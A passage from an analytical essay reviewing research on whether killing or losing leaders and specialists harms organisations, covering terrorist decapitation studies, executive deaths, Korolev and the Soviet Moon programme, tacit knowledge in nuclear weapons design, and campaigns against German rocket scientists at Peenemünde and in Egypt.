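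Democracies have rules for replacing a leader and many people who can veto a successor's plans, so one death changes little. In an autocracy, much more depends on who is in charge. An earlier study by the same two economists, of leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, similarly found that economic growth changed after the deaths of autocrats but not of democratic leaders. In all of this work, the country typically changes course but its government keeps functioning. The change is also an average, so an assassin could not have counted on causing it or on liking the successor.

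### Why the studies disagree

In 2019 Jordan returned to the question with a much larger dataset of 1,276 killings and arrests between 1970 and 2016. *Leadership Decapitation* found no significant effect on whether groups survived. The most active groups became more active after losing leaders. Jordan left out failed attempts, so her data cannot be used to compare successful attempts with failed ones.

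| Study | Leaders lost | Comparison | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | 298 cases, 1945–2004 | Groups that never lost a leader | 53% of groups collapsed, against 70% |
| Price | 204 cases, 1970–2008 | Groups that had not lost a leader | 3.6 to 6.7 times as likely to end |
| Johnston | 46 of 118 attempts, 1975–2003 | Failed attempts | 27 points likelier to end that year |
| Jordan, 2019 | 1,276 cases, 1970–2016 | Groups that had not lost a leader | No significant effect on survival |

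The findings differ partly because the researchers defined "leader" differently. Price and Johnston counted only the person or people at the very top, while Jordan also counted senior figures below them. Jordan's results show that losing the top leader is more likely to stop a group's activity than losing a deputy, so including deputies would tend to make the measured effect smaller.

The studies also conflict on which groups are fragile. Jordan argues that a group can survive the loss of its leader if it has a bureaucracy, popular support or an ideology that doesn't depend on one person to explain it. A bureaucracy divides up the work and writes down the rules, so a deputy can take over. Supporters provide money and recruits no matter who is in charge. She expects large, old, religious and separatist groups to be the most resilient, and her data broadly support this. Price found that size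 made no difference and that religious groups were especially vulnerable, which he attributes to their leaders' role in interpreting doctrine. Johnston found that removing a leader had a larger effect in campaigns that had lasted more than ten years, the opposite of what Jordan and Price found for older groups. That result comes from only 27 observations, and the length of a campaign is not quite the same as the age of a group.

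Peruvian police captured Abimael Guzmán, the founder of the Maoist group Shining Path, in 1992, and scholars disagree about the effect. Johnston says the capture crippled the group's bid for power. Jordan says the group withstood it because Guzmán's ideas were by then well established, and that the group was already in decline when the authorities arrested his successor in 1999. Both can be right, since a group can lose any realistic chance of winning and still survive for years. Whether the capture worked depends on whether success means preventing the group from taking power or ending it altogether.

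Freeman (2014), in *A Theory of Terrorist Leadership and its Consequences for Leadership Targeting*, offers a way to reconcile some of these findings. He argues that the effect of removing a leader depends on what the leader was doing for the group, such as inspiring followers or directing operations. If so, a group's age, size and bureaucracy would be only rough guides to how much of that work others had taken over.

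Johnston's evidence seems the strongest on short-term effects, because near misses are a better comparison than groups that nobody attacked. It suggests that removing a leader can help a government that is also fighting the group in other ways, and Johnston says that it works better as part of a wider campaign than on its own. None of the four studies suggests that organisations usually collapse soon after losing a leader.

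### Leadership killings since 2019

Jordan's theory has had a limited test since she finished her book. She predicted that Islamic State would easily choose a successor if its leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, died. He died during an American raid in October 2019, and the group named a successor within a week. By the end of 2023 it had lost and replaced three more leaders. It did not recover its former strength, but it had already lost the last of its territory in Syria and Iraq months before Baghdadi died.

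Hezbollah has lost two leaders to Israeli attacks. After the first was killed in 1992, Hassan Nasrallah took over and made the group much more powerful, which shows that a successor can be more capable than the victim. Israel killed Nasrallah in September 2024 and his expected successor a few days later. Hezbollah chose Naim Qassem as leader in October and accepted a ceasefire in November, although it had previously said it would keep fighting until the war in Gaza ended. The group survived but was weaker. Israel had also killed many of its commanders, wounded thousands of its members and invaded southern Lebanon, so it is impossible to say how much Nasrallah's death contributed to the group's weakening or to its acceptance of the ceasefire.

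Research on the killing of scientists is at an earlier stage. In February 2026, Jordan still listed a study on the subject with Rachel Whitlark as work in progress. The study concerns people such as Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the senior Iranian nuclear scientist assassinated in 2020.

### What carries over to companies and laboratories

Price argues that losing a leader threatens an organisation only if the leader matters to its performance and is hard to replace. He thinks terrorist groups meet both conditions because they are violent, secret and built around a set of values. Violence makes followers rely on a charismatic leader, secrecy discourages written procedures, and the group needs someone who can make people believe in its values. Leaders may also avoid training a deputy who could overthrow them.

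Most technical organisations differ on nearly all of these points. A company has a board that can appoint a new chief executive, and its contracts, budgets and records survive the old one. A state weapons programme may be secret, but it usually has a ministry behind it. Some technologists work for a cause, and a founder may be the person who persuades everyone else that an odd idea will succeed. Still, the pay and status of running a technical organisation attract candidates in a way that leading a hunted terrorist cell does not.

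Price's comparison with drug cartels is helpful because cartels are violent and secret but exist to make money. Colombian forces killed Pablo Escobar, the head of the Medellín cartel, in 1993 with American help, and the cocaine industry carried on without him. A leaked American customs report from 2010 concluded that removing important cartel figures had no effect on the drug trade. Rivals were ready to supply the same customers. A technology with several competing developers resembles the cocaine trade in one respect, which is that demand remains when one organisation ends.

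The argument about martyrs may apply less well to technologists. Johnston doubts that killing a militant leader does much to rally followers, partly because the leader may be unpopular and the government's informers are often members of the group. A murdered engineer's colleagues are less likely to have wanted the engineer gone, so a study of insurgents is weak evidence of how those colleagues would react.

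Economists have studied the sudden deaths of chief executives for the same reason that Jones and Olken studied near misses. Companies often dismiss their leaders when business is bad, so it is hard to tell from an ordinary change of chief executive how much the old one contributed, but the timing of a fatal heart attack is more or less random.

The results suggest that chief executives matter, though not always for the better. Timothy Quigley, Craig Crossland and Robert Campbell examined 240 unexpected deaths at American public companies between 1950 and 2009. They found that share prices moved more sharply, whether up or down, after deaths in later decades. Some prices rise after a death, presumably because investors expect the successor to do better. A 1985 study by W. Bruce Johnson and colleagues found that this was common when the dead executive was the company's founder.

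Share prices reflect only what investors expect. To see how companies themselves change, Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce studied chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to performance, including death. Investment and borrowing policies changed no more than usual afterwards, which casts doubt on the idea that each new chief executive takes a company in a new direction. But Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon found that Danish companies became less profitable when their chief executive was in hospital. Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide studied the deaths of more than 500 Norwegian entrepreneurs and found large and lasting damage to their firms' growth.

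The Norwegian result is the best evidence that a business can depend heavily on one person. But it covers how individual firms fared, most of them small, and not whether the technology they used survived. If a firm shrinks and its staff and customers go to a competitor, the work continues there. The deaths were also natural, so they gave nobody a reason to fear for their own life or to carry on in defiance. Murders of chief executives are too rare to study statistically. A gunman killed Brian Thompson, chief executive of the American health insurer UnitedHealthcare, in December 2024, and the company named his successor seven weeks later.

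### Sergei Korolev and the Soviet Moon programme

Sergei Korolev's death, from natural causes, is the one people most often blame for the failure of a large technical programme. Korolev led the design bureau that launched the first satellite in 1957 and the first person into space in 1961. He was in charge of the Soviet attempt to land a cosmonaut on the Moon when he died during surgery in January 1966. His deputy, Vasily Mishin, took over. The bureau's Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its test flights between 1969 and 1972. The government replaced Mishin in 1974, work on the rocket stopped, and no cosmonaut ever reached the Moon.

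The argument that Korolev's death was decisive rests more on his authority than on his engineering. The Soviet space effort was split among bureaus that competed for money and for the favour of party leaders. Korolev had the reputation and contacts to get decisions made, and Mishin, his deputy and successor, had much less of either. Under decapitation theory, losing a leader in this kind of role could do serious harm, because his deputy would not inherit the friendships he had built over twenty years or the political favours he was owed.

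However, most of the programme's worst problems began while Korolev was alive. The Soviet leadership did not formally commit to a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after President Kennedy had set the American goal, and it never spent nearly as much as the United States. Korolev had also fallen out with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, over which fuels to use. He turned instead to a designer of aircraft engines, whose rocket engines were smaller, so the N1's first stage needed 30. To save time and money, the programme's leaders also decided not to build a stand for test-firing the whole first stage before a flight. The first stage failed in all four launches.

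The schedule also suggests that the Soviets would have lost the race to the Moon even if Korolev had lived. The 1964 decision called for a landing in 1967 or 1968, but the N1 was already running late when he died and did not fly until February 1969. The Americans landed that July. To beat them, Korolev would have had to make up the delay and fix a rocket that his successors could not get to work in four attempts. He might have found more money or insisted on better testing, and the N1 might then have flown successfully in the 1970s. Mishin later blamed the late start and the lack of funds, although he had an obvious interest in doing so.

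Korolev's death probably made a struggling programme worse, but there is little reason to think that it would probably have succeeded had he lived. The programme continued for eight years without him, and his bureau outlived it. In 1971 the bureau helped put the first space station into orbit, and descendants of the rocket he designed in the 1950s still carry crews into space.

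## Expertise: what a field loses when a specialist dies

An engineer with no authority may still be the only person on a programme who can do a particular job. Killing that engineer could delay the work even if the organisation has a capable leader and plenty of money. The length of the delay depends partly on what form the knowledge takes.

*Explicit knowledge* is anything people can put into words or symbols, and so store, copy and send to strangers. A newcomer can get it from a manual, whereas tacit knowledge must be learned from another person or by repeating the original trial and error. Most people who can ride a bicycle could not write instructions that would keep a beginner upright, so children learn by practising while an adult holds the saddle. In a laboratory, tacit knowledge might be a technician's sense that a mixture looks wrong, or a designer's feel for which simplifications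 in a calculation will matter.

### Could the world forget how to build nuclear weapons?

The most ambitious claim about tacit knowledge comes from two sociologists, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They argued that the world could, in a qualified sense, "uninvent" the bomb. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Explicit knowledge that many people have copied is almost impossible to lose, and the general principles of nuclear weapons have been public for decades.
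2. Tacit knowledge passes from person to person and fades without practice, so it can die with the last people who have it.
3. Designing a nuclear weapon takes tacit knowledge as well as explicit knowledge.
4. If designers stopped work for long enough and trained no successors, part of what they knew would therefore disappear, however many documents survived.
5. Anyone who later wanted the weapons would have to reinvent them, at least in part, because copying the documents would not be enough.

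Most of the argument depends on the third premise. Some of the evidence for it comes from Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. The physicists had expected that producing the nuclear material would be the hard part. One of them, Eugene Wigner, advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory because its task would be too easy, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi's own summary in The Independent. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering work the physicists had underestimated.

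The pair also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, and found that designers relied heavily on judgement built up through testing. Their best evidence is probably that the Soviet Union and Britain both began by trying to copy an American design, yet had to work out a good deal for themselves, even though documents should help most with copying. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a description of the American bomb in June 1945, and the first Soviet test came four years later. However, the Soviets spent some of that time producing the nuclear material and some checking information that their leaders did not entirely trust.

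The break in the fourth step would have to be very long. In *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the article, MacKenzie (1996) suggests "say, two generations". A much shorter break did some damage when the United States stopped testing for three years from 1958. Some senior staff left towards the end of it, and staff from that time recalled that their colleagues came to trust computer calculations too much. A later test showed that they had badly underestimated how ageing affected some of the weapons. But the country kept its arsenal throughout and went back to designing new weapons.

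MacKenzie gives three reasons not to overstate the argument. Everyone now knows that the weapons work, which would encourage anyone trying to build them again. Some of the relevant skills also exist in other industries, including civilian nuclear power. And nobody can rule out an easier route to a crude weapon, since past programmes mostly aimed at something more sophisticated.

Reinvention would also take time and money. Los Alamos opened in the spring of 1943 and tested a bomb in July 1945, with enormous resources but without knowing for certain that it could be done. Losing the tacit knowledge would therefore delay a rich and determined state by some years, and might deter a poorer one. The article compares the need for tacit knowledge to friction, which slows things down.

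The United States has since lost and recovered a much smaller skill, the making of a classified warhead material known as Fogbank. It stopped production around the end of the 1980s. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and nearly everyone who had made Fogbank was gone. Engineers produced it again, after delays and extra expense. They found that the original process had depended on an impurity whose importance the first makers hadn't recognized, so even perfect records of their knowledge would have left it out.

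All of this concerns governments that choose to stop. After an attack on a programme, the sponsor still wants the weapon, and the survivors can start training replacements immediately. Even when a government is willing, lost skill is only part of what makes disarmament last. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, lists it alongside the dismantling of materials and institutions, a change in how people regard the weapons, and new forms of governance.

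### What collaborators lose

Economists have studied the loss of experts much as they studied the sudden deaths of chief executives. They follow the colleagues of scientists and inventors who died young or unexpectedly, and compare the change in those colleagues' output with the change among similar people who did not lose a colleague. The comparison accounts for general trends, such as people publishing less as they get older.

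*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) studied 112 eminent American life scientists who died suddenly while still active, and 5,267 people who had published with them. The co-authors' output, weighted by how often the journals are cited, fell by 8%, or by 5% excluding papers written with the dead scientist, and did not recover. The loss therefore went beyond joint papers that never appeared. The drop became clear only three or four years after the death, perhaps because the dead scientist's last ideas took that long to run out.

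Close collaborators' output did not fall significantly more than that of people who had written only a paper or two with the star. It should have if the main problem had been the loss of the star's work on shared projects. The fall was larger among co-authors who worked on similar topics to the star, and it did not depend on the star's connections to the bodies that award grants. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the co-authors had mainly lost a source of ideas, though the study could not rule out every kind of lost patronage.

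Most engineers on a technology programme are not stars, so *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (2018) may be a better guide. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell used American patent and tax records to find 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger, and 14,150 surviving co-inventors. They matched each dead inventor with a living one of the same age who had applied for the same number of patents, and used the living inventor's co-inventors as the comparison. Eight years after the death, the survivors were earning 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%.

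Here, survivors who had worked more closely with the dead inventor did lose more, and most of the missing patents were ones the pair would have produced together. Partnerships also seemed to become more valuable as two people learned how to work with each other, so an equally clever replacement would start at a disadvantage.

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists from German universities, most of them because they were Jewish. The economist Fabian Waldinger studied the effects of these dismissals. According to Jaravel and colleagues, he found that losing a co-author of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

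Losses of this size are serious for the people concerned but small in a large programme. Suppose a specialist works closely with five others in a team of 100, and everyone contributes equally. The specialist dies, nobody replaces them, and the five become permanently 15% less productive. The team loses 1% of its output from the death itself and another 0.75% from the five's lower productivity. *k* in the earlier formula for delay is then about 0.98, and a programme with five years left finishes about a month late.

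That calculation holds only if the other 99 can carry on working. If they are all waiting for something only the specialist could do, the delay is roughly the time it takes someone else to learn the job.

### What departments and employers lose

When a scientist dies, an employer can move people and money into the gap, but co-authors cannot. In *Filling the Gap*, Poege, Gaessler and colleagues (2022) examined 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in German corporate research. Overall, the surviving co-inventors produced about 2% fewer patents in the following years. Those who worked for a different employer produced about 5% fewer, while those who shared the dead inventor's employer showed no decline.

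Survivors at the same employer were also more likely to win promotion and less likely to leave. Poege and colleagues think this is because the employer suddenly needed them more, which let them ask for better conditions and more resources. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect, since they observed careers and patents, not the negotiations. The firm may also have taken those resources from other projects, and this comparison would not capture any resulting losses there. A government that gives one programme priority could likewise take resources from others.

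Coworkers who had never invented with the dead person seem to have been largely unaffected. In this group, Jaravel and colleagues found no sign that a general disruption of the firm explained the co-inventors' losses. Waldinger similarly found that the German dismissals did not make the remaining scientists at the same university less productive, unless they had co-authored work with the dismissed scientists.

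A department can decline even if everyone who stays works as well as before. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science* (2016), Waldinger compared university departments that lost scientists to the dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombing. Losing scientists reduced a department's output more than losing a similar share of its buildings. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists were still producing less decades later. This fits his earlier finding if the departments failed to hire equally good replacements.

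The comparison supports the common belief that people are harder to replace than equipment, at least in university science. But Nazi Germany was a poor test of how well a determined sponsor can replace experts, because it had caused the shortage and barred many of the best candidates. Many of the dismissed scientists also kept working abroad. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that American patenting rose in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States. Germany's loss was therefore larger than the world's, but the difference would have been smaller if the scientists had died.

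Expertise can survive even when an organisation disappears. Baghai, Silva and Ye, in *Teams and Bankruptcy*, found that American inventors who depended on a team produced fewer and less influential patents after their company went bankrupt. But former colleagues often moved together to a new firm, and those who did became more productive. Researchers who move between AI companies likewise take much of what they know with them.

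### What the field loses

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins mainly because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*. They used the papers of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active to define 3,076 small research areas in which those scientists had worked. They then compared these areas with about 31,000 similar ones whose leading scientists were still alive.

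Publications by the dead scientists' co-authors in these areas fell by 20.7%, but publications by everyone else rose by 8.6%. The total depends on how much of the work each group was doing before the death:

| Who wrote the articles | Share before the death | Change afterwards | Effect on the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former co-authors | 11% | −20.7% | −2.3 points |
| Everyone else | 89% | +8.6% | +7.7 points |
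| All | 100% | | +5.4 points |

This rough sum is close to the 5.2% rise that Azoulay and colleagues estimated directly, although their estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Without the outsiders' gains, the total would have fallen by only about 2%, because the co-authors had been writing only a small share of it. Those gains took about five years to fully offset the co-authors' losses.

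After a star's death, the number of articles by non-collaborators that later ranked among the most cited 1% rose by about 38%. Most of the extra articles came from people who had published little or nothing in the area before, and who drew less on the dead scientist's work. Few of the stars could have kept these people out, since only three of the 452 had recently sat on the panels that review grant applications. Outsiders may instead have been reluctant to compete with someone so eminent.

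"Gain" may be too strong, because the totals leave out the dead scientists' own articles and so don't subtract those they would have gone on to write. Some of the 20.7% fall may also come from co-authors switching topics, since that figure covers only their work in the star's areas. The earlier study, which counted everything co-authors published, found a much smaller drop.

A sponsor should also be wary of taking comfort from these results. Newcomers took the research in new directions, which may be good for medicine but is little help to a programme that needs one particular device to work. Fewer of them seemed to enter areas where researchers mostly collaborated with each other, though the difference was not statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to sciences such as particle physics, where huge teams share expensive equipment.

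### What the technology loses

No comparable study measures what happens to a whole technology when a specialist dies. A technology can draw on several fields and have many sponsors, so one death usually affects an even smaller share of the work. Rudolf Diesel disappeared from a steamer in 1913, when his engine was still fairly new. Companies in several countries were already building it under licence, and they went on improving it without him.

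His death could have done far more harm twenty years earlier, when he was still trying to get the first engine to run. Someone else might have built a similar engine later, but nobody can say when. A technology depends most on individuals when only a few people believe in it, which is also when outsiders have the least reason to think it matters.

A specialist's death can harm the technology much less than it harms the specialist's collaborators. The co-authors lose a partner or a source of ideas, and may never fully recover. The specialist's employer can reassign staff, other researchers can take up the same questions, and rival developers may hardly notice. But the loss shrinks at each step only if other people are able to do the work and want to do it.

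### What makes a specialist easier to replace

Publication helps because it records some of what a specialist knows, which gives a successor somewhere to start, and lets strangers learn that the problem exists. Having several teams work on the same problem protects a field more, since each develops its own tacit knowledge. If one team loses a specialist, it may be able to hire from another or copy its approach.

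Overlapping roles make a programme much less likely to lose a skill. Suppose each person with a skill has a one-in-ten chance of dying, retiring or resigning before a newcomer has learned it. If only one person has the skill, the programme has a 10% chance of losing it. With two people the chance falls to 1%, and with three to 0.1%. This holds only if the departures are unrelated, which they are not when a government dismisses a whole group at once.

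Training gives more people the skill and shows which parts of it nobody has written down, but it depends on good teachers. In another study of the Nazi dismissals, Waldinger found that doctoral students in mathematics did worse in their later careers when their departments lost eminent professors. A programme's current staff may be able to manage without its best teachers, but the full effect of losing them may not appear for years.

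Secrecy weakens most of these protections. Specialists cannot publish, and recruits may not know that the job exists. The outsiders who revived the research areas in the 2019 study could not have done so for a problem they had never heard of. This is one reason findings about biologists may not apply to Iran's weapons specialists. Compartments, rules that let people know only what their own job requires, can make the loss worse by stopping colleagues from learning each other's work.

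A secret programme can be more compartmented in some parts than in others. Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, held regular meetings where scientists discussed each other's problems, although the army preferred to keep them apart. The laboratory gave many of its staff a broad view of the work.

A shortage of specialists is harder to overcome. A programme with a dozen specialists may have only one in each subject, and a country with few universities may have no replacement. If the country has related civilian industries, it can retrain people whose skills are close enough. Otherwise it has to train new specialists from the beginning or recruit abroad, which may take too long for the programme.

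These conditions can also change after a death. A sponsor may not realise how much it depends on one person until that person is gone, but it can then write more down, assign deputies and train more people. This slows the programme a little at first, because it takes experts away from their normal work, but it may make losing a second specialist less damaging than losing the first.

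## Weapons programmes that depended on a few experts: Germany, Egypt and Iraq

Killing an expert ought to do the most damage to a secret weapons project in a country with few specialists, and several governments have acted on that reasoning. Jordan and Whitlark's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists* draws on nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four states did this: the United States, Israel, Britain and the Soviet Union. The scientists worked on nine national programmes, and those of Egypt, Iran and Iraq have been targeted most often since 1950.

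Jordan and Whitlark conclude that the tactic may delay a nuclear weapon but is unlikely to destroy a programme by itself, and that it could make a government want the weapon more. Their data could hardly support a stronger conclusion, because the hundred cases come from nine programmes and so provide only nine outcomes to explain. The cases also include very different acts. Some of the earliest come from the race between Allied and Soviet forces to seize German scientists, partly to employ them. Many of the later attacks are only alleged, because the suspected states rarely admit anything.

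Whitlark discussed an earlier version of the list, with 48 killings, at NDISC, a security studies centre at the University of Notre Dame. She remarked that 48 is a small number if the tactic works and a large one if it doesn't. The total doesn't show whether the tactic works, so it is more useful to look closely at the programmes where violence seems most likely to have worked.

### The raid on Peenemünde

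In the spring of 1943 British intelligence detected a German rocket programme at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, where Wernher von Braun's engineers were developing the missile later called the V-2. About 600 British bombers attacked on the night of 17 August. The raid was very different from an assassination, but according to Neufeld (2020), in *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”*, the planners wanted to kill the engineers as well as disrupt the project. Neufeld considers the raid only a partial success.

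The raid killed only two members of the German rocket team, according to *Operation Hydra*: Walter Thiel, a specialist in rocket engines, and a chief engineer named Walther. The historians Frederick Ordway and Mitchell Sharpe, quoted by Defense Media Network, thought that not killing more of the staff was perhaps the raid's greatest failure. In an account reproduced by The National Archives, John Searby, who directed the bombers over the target, later wrote that 250 scientific workers had died. That seems far too high, since the local cemetery has plaques for only about 180 German victims of all kinds. The bombs also killed hundreds of foreign workers in a nearby labour camp.

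Estimates of the delay differ even more. Searby put it at six months and Bomber Command at four to six months, but Walter Dornberger, the German officer in charge, thought it was four to six weeks, according to Hunt, in *Lost In Space*. Both sides had reasons to bias their figures, since the British had lost 41 aircraft and Dornberger had a programme to defend. Dornberger's estimate was also for research and development, and the laboratories were mostly undamaged, unlike the production workshops. But even for production, Defense Media Network gives a delay of only about six weeks.

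The length of the delay could have mattered a great deal. The first V-2s hit Paris and London on 8 September 1944. If the raid delayed them by four to six weeks, they might otherwise have arrived around the beginning of August. If it delayed them by four to six months, they might otherwise have arrived between March and May, before the Allied landings in Normandy.

Evidence from before the raid makes the shorter delay more likely. A British intelligence report of June 1943, reproduced by German History in Documents and Images, noted that the Germans were having trouble controlling the rocket in flight. It suggested that the engineers preferred to wait until at least 1944, although Hitler wanted to use the weapon within months. If flight problems were already delaying the rocket, the loss of workshop time may have added little further delay.

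Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, describes Thiel as the only really irreplaceable loss, but the V-2 had already flown successfully in October 1942, ten months before he died. His death therefore probably did more harm to later engines than to the V-2's. The programme's own leaders may have done as much damage. In August 1944 Heinrich Himmler handed it to an SS general, Hans Kammler, who sent up to 100 confused and contradictory telegrams a day.

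The raid also moved production to a former mine near Nordhausen, in central Germany. According to Hunt, between 15,000 and 25,000 slave workers died in the camps there. Germany went on to launch about 3,000 V-2s, so the raid did not halt the programme. It caused a delay, most likely of weeks, though the length is uncertain. The deaths of Thiel and Walther probably account for very little of that delay.

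American planners also considered kidnapping or killing a German atomic physicist, Werner Heisenberg. *Nuclear Scientists as Assassination Targets*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, treats such plots as "products of desperation", which states turn to when they see no military or diplomatic answer to a threat to their existence. The Americans never carried out the plan, which would have achieved very little. German physicists had made only limited progress, and Neufeld thinks it very unlikely that Germany could have built the huge plants needed for a bomb while under Allied air attack. States attack the programmes they fear most, even though these may be far from success.

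### Egypt's rockets

Israel's campaign against Egypt's rocket programme in the early 1960s looks more like a success, because the foreign experts went home and Egypt never got a usable rocket from them. After the Suez war of 1956, President Gamal Abdel Nasser had decided that rockets could help him match Israel's military strength. From 1958 his agents recruited up to 600 foreign specialists, mainly Germans and Austrians, but most of them worked on jet aircraft. In *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“*, a history based on Austrian, German and Swiss archives, Riegler (2014) puts the German rocket team at no more than 20.

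Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* recounts that in July 1962 Nasser announced four successful tests of rockets that could reach anywhere in Israel. Weeks later the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, obtained a letter from Wolfgang Pilz, a leading German on the project, that listed parts for 900 missiles.

Isser Harel, the head of the Mossad, saw an opportunity in the rockets' main defect, a guidance system that barely worked. According to the Jerusalem Post's *An atmosphere of near panic*, an extract from Ronen Bergman's history of Israeli assassinations, he reasoned that this left Egypt unable to begin mass production without the Germans, so the project would collapse if they left. But the defect was also a reason to think the project might fail even if they stayed.

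The Mossad started with threatening letters. In September 1962 its agents abducted Heinz Krug, who bought supplies for the project from an office in Munich, and they later killed him. In November an explosion badly injured Pilz's secretary, and another the next day killed five Egyptian workers. Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist, survived an attempt on his life in West Germany the following February. The Los Angeles Times' *Shamir Ran Mossad Hit Squad, Paper Says* adds two failed attempts to kill a rocket scientist, citing the Israeli newspaper Haaretz. Riegler's account of the campaign includes no German rocket engineers among the dead. The violence removed almost no expertise, so if it worked, it must have been mainly by frightening people.

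### The cost to Israel

The campaign became public in March 1963, when Swiss police in Basel arrested Joseph Ben-Gal, an Israeli, and Otto Joklik, an Austrian who had briefly worked for Egypt. They had told the daughter of Paul Goercke, one of the rocket specialists, that nobody could guarantee her father's safety unless he gave up his work by the end of the month. A court sentenced each man to two months in prison.

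The scandal came at a bad time for Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion. West Germany was secretly supplying Israel with arms and had promised it a $500 million loan, and Harel's anti-German leaks to the press were undermining relations between the two countries. Israel's defence ministry and armed forces also reassessed the threat and found no evidence that Egypt was working on weapons of mass destruction. Israeli officials now decided that Joklik was a charlatan. He had been the source of some of the most frightening claims, including a plan for two atomic bombs.

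Harel resigned on 25 March. Ben-Gurion told the cabinet that he had not accepted Harel's "political evaluations", according to the JTA news agency's report *Chief of Israel’s Security Services Resigns; Germany Is the Issue*. *The effectiveness of coercive intelligence disclosure* (Riemer and Podeh, 2026) uses Israel's publicity about the scientists as an example of how such campaigns can fall short of their aims or backfire.

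The Mossad has since released its own history of the affair, written in 1982. According to *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Oren, 2022), the agency's historians thought the affair may have been exaggerated and weren't certain it had been worth it. Harel had given spying on Arab countries a lower priority while he pursued the Germans across Europe. His agents also photographed 30,000 pages of documents within several weeks, which kept analysts from other important work.

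### Why the Germans left Egypt

Riegler's account of the departures runs from before the first attack until six years after the Basel arrests:

| Who left | When | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Eugen Sänger, founder of the Stuttgart institute that supplied most of the rocket team | 1961 | A West German minister demanded that the institute dismiss everyone working for Egypt |
| About 100 scientists | From spring 1964 | Egypt stopped paying some salaries, and Goercke and others found attractive jobs at home |
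| Pilz | 1965 | He was the last of the leading rocket scientists |
| The remaining foreign rocket experts | From mid-1967 | The rockets were still nowhere near ready for use |
| The remaining aircraft staff | 1969 | Egypt dismissed them to save money |

Other sources date the end of Egypt's rocket programme differently. FAS's *Missile Programs* says Egypt cancelled it in 1966, when the West German government stopped the cooperation. That fits poorly with Riegler's account, in which the government tried and failed to pass a law against the cooperation.

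News reports from the time are also hard to reconcile. When Goercke and at least four other rocket experts were leaving, JTA quoted Germans in Cairo who insisted that the rocket team was "virtually intact" and that about 500 Germans were still working on rockets and jets. Another JTA report said that at least 80 German experts had gone home in five months. A third confirmed that no German held a senior position in the missile programme any longer, though Nasser was trying to recruit replacements. These reports may all be roughly right, since some concern a few senior rocket scientists and others concern hundreds of aircraft workers.

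Fear probably influenced some of those who left. Three years after resigning, Harel declared the campaign a success and said that a German with an offer to work against Israel now "thinks twice", according to JTA's *Campaign to Remove German Nuclear Scientists from Egypt Successful*. Joklik told the court in Basel that he had quit partly because Krug's disappearance alarmed him. Neither is a good witness, because Harel was defending the operation that had cost him his job and Joklik seems to have invented much of his scientific career. Pilz left Cairo secretly, which looks like fear, but he may have been hiding from the Egyptians, who sometimes tried to stop people from leaving.

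The timing of the departures does not fit well with fear as the cause. The worst of the violence came between September 1962 and February 1963, and the wave of departures began more than a year later. Frightened experts might have waited for their contracts to run out, but Pilz, who said his ran until the summer of 1964, stayed until 1965. JTA attributed the later departures to a lack of hard currency for salaries, money from the West German government and industry, and low morale over a diplomatic quarrel between Egypt and West Germany, and did not list the attacks as a reason.

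The aircraft workers' departures also suggest that fear was not the main reason people left. JTA's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* relayed unconfirmed reports that two of about ten German rocket scientists had left. At one aircraft factory, 120 engineers and skilled workers, 60% of the staff, had given notice. The known attacks mainly targeted people connected with the rockets, so fear should have driven the rocket scientists out first.

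A better argument for the campaign is that it may have helped to produce the job offers. On 26 March 1963, just over three weeks after the Basel arrests, Hans Globke, a senior official in the West German chancellery, suggested finding the scientists other work because a law to stop them was hardly feasible. If the scandal prompted this, the violence helped by embarrassing West Germany into outbidding Egypt. But Israel was also pressing West Germany through diplomacy, and West Germany needed rocket engineers anyway because it had joined the European launcher project that used Britain's Blue Streak.

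### Would Egypt's rockets have worked anyway?

Egypt was struggling even with the Germans' help. In 1965 the Austrian ambassador in Cairo heard that the rockets still had no guidance equipment, the hardest part to make. Riegler concludes that Israeli sabotage was not the main reason for the programme's decline. Egypt never had the industry it needed, and the work suffered from technical failures, a shortage of skilled people and overspending. Owen Sirrs's history of the programme, reviewed in Middle East Quarterly, calls the Germans its "center of gravity" but also describes repeated setbacks and an inept bureaucracy.

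Egypt's earlier record supports this. Its first attempt at rocket artillery, after the 1948 war, never reached production, and NTI's *Egypt Missile Overview* covers 1948 to 1970 under the heading "Decades of Failure".

The jet fighter is the closest comparison available. It had the same sponsor and also relied on German and Austrian engineers, but its staff faced much less violence. It too fell behind schedule and ran short of foreign currency, and in 1969 Egypt abandoned it in favour of importing Soviet MiGs. The comparison is imperfect, since the threats may also have worried the aircraft engineers, but it suggests that a project like this could fail in Egypt without an assassination campaign.

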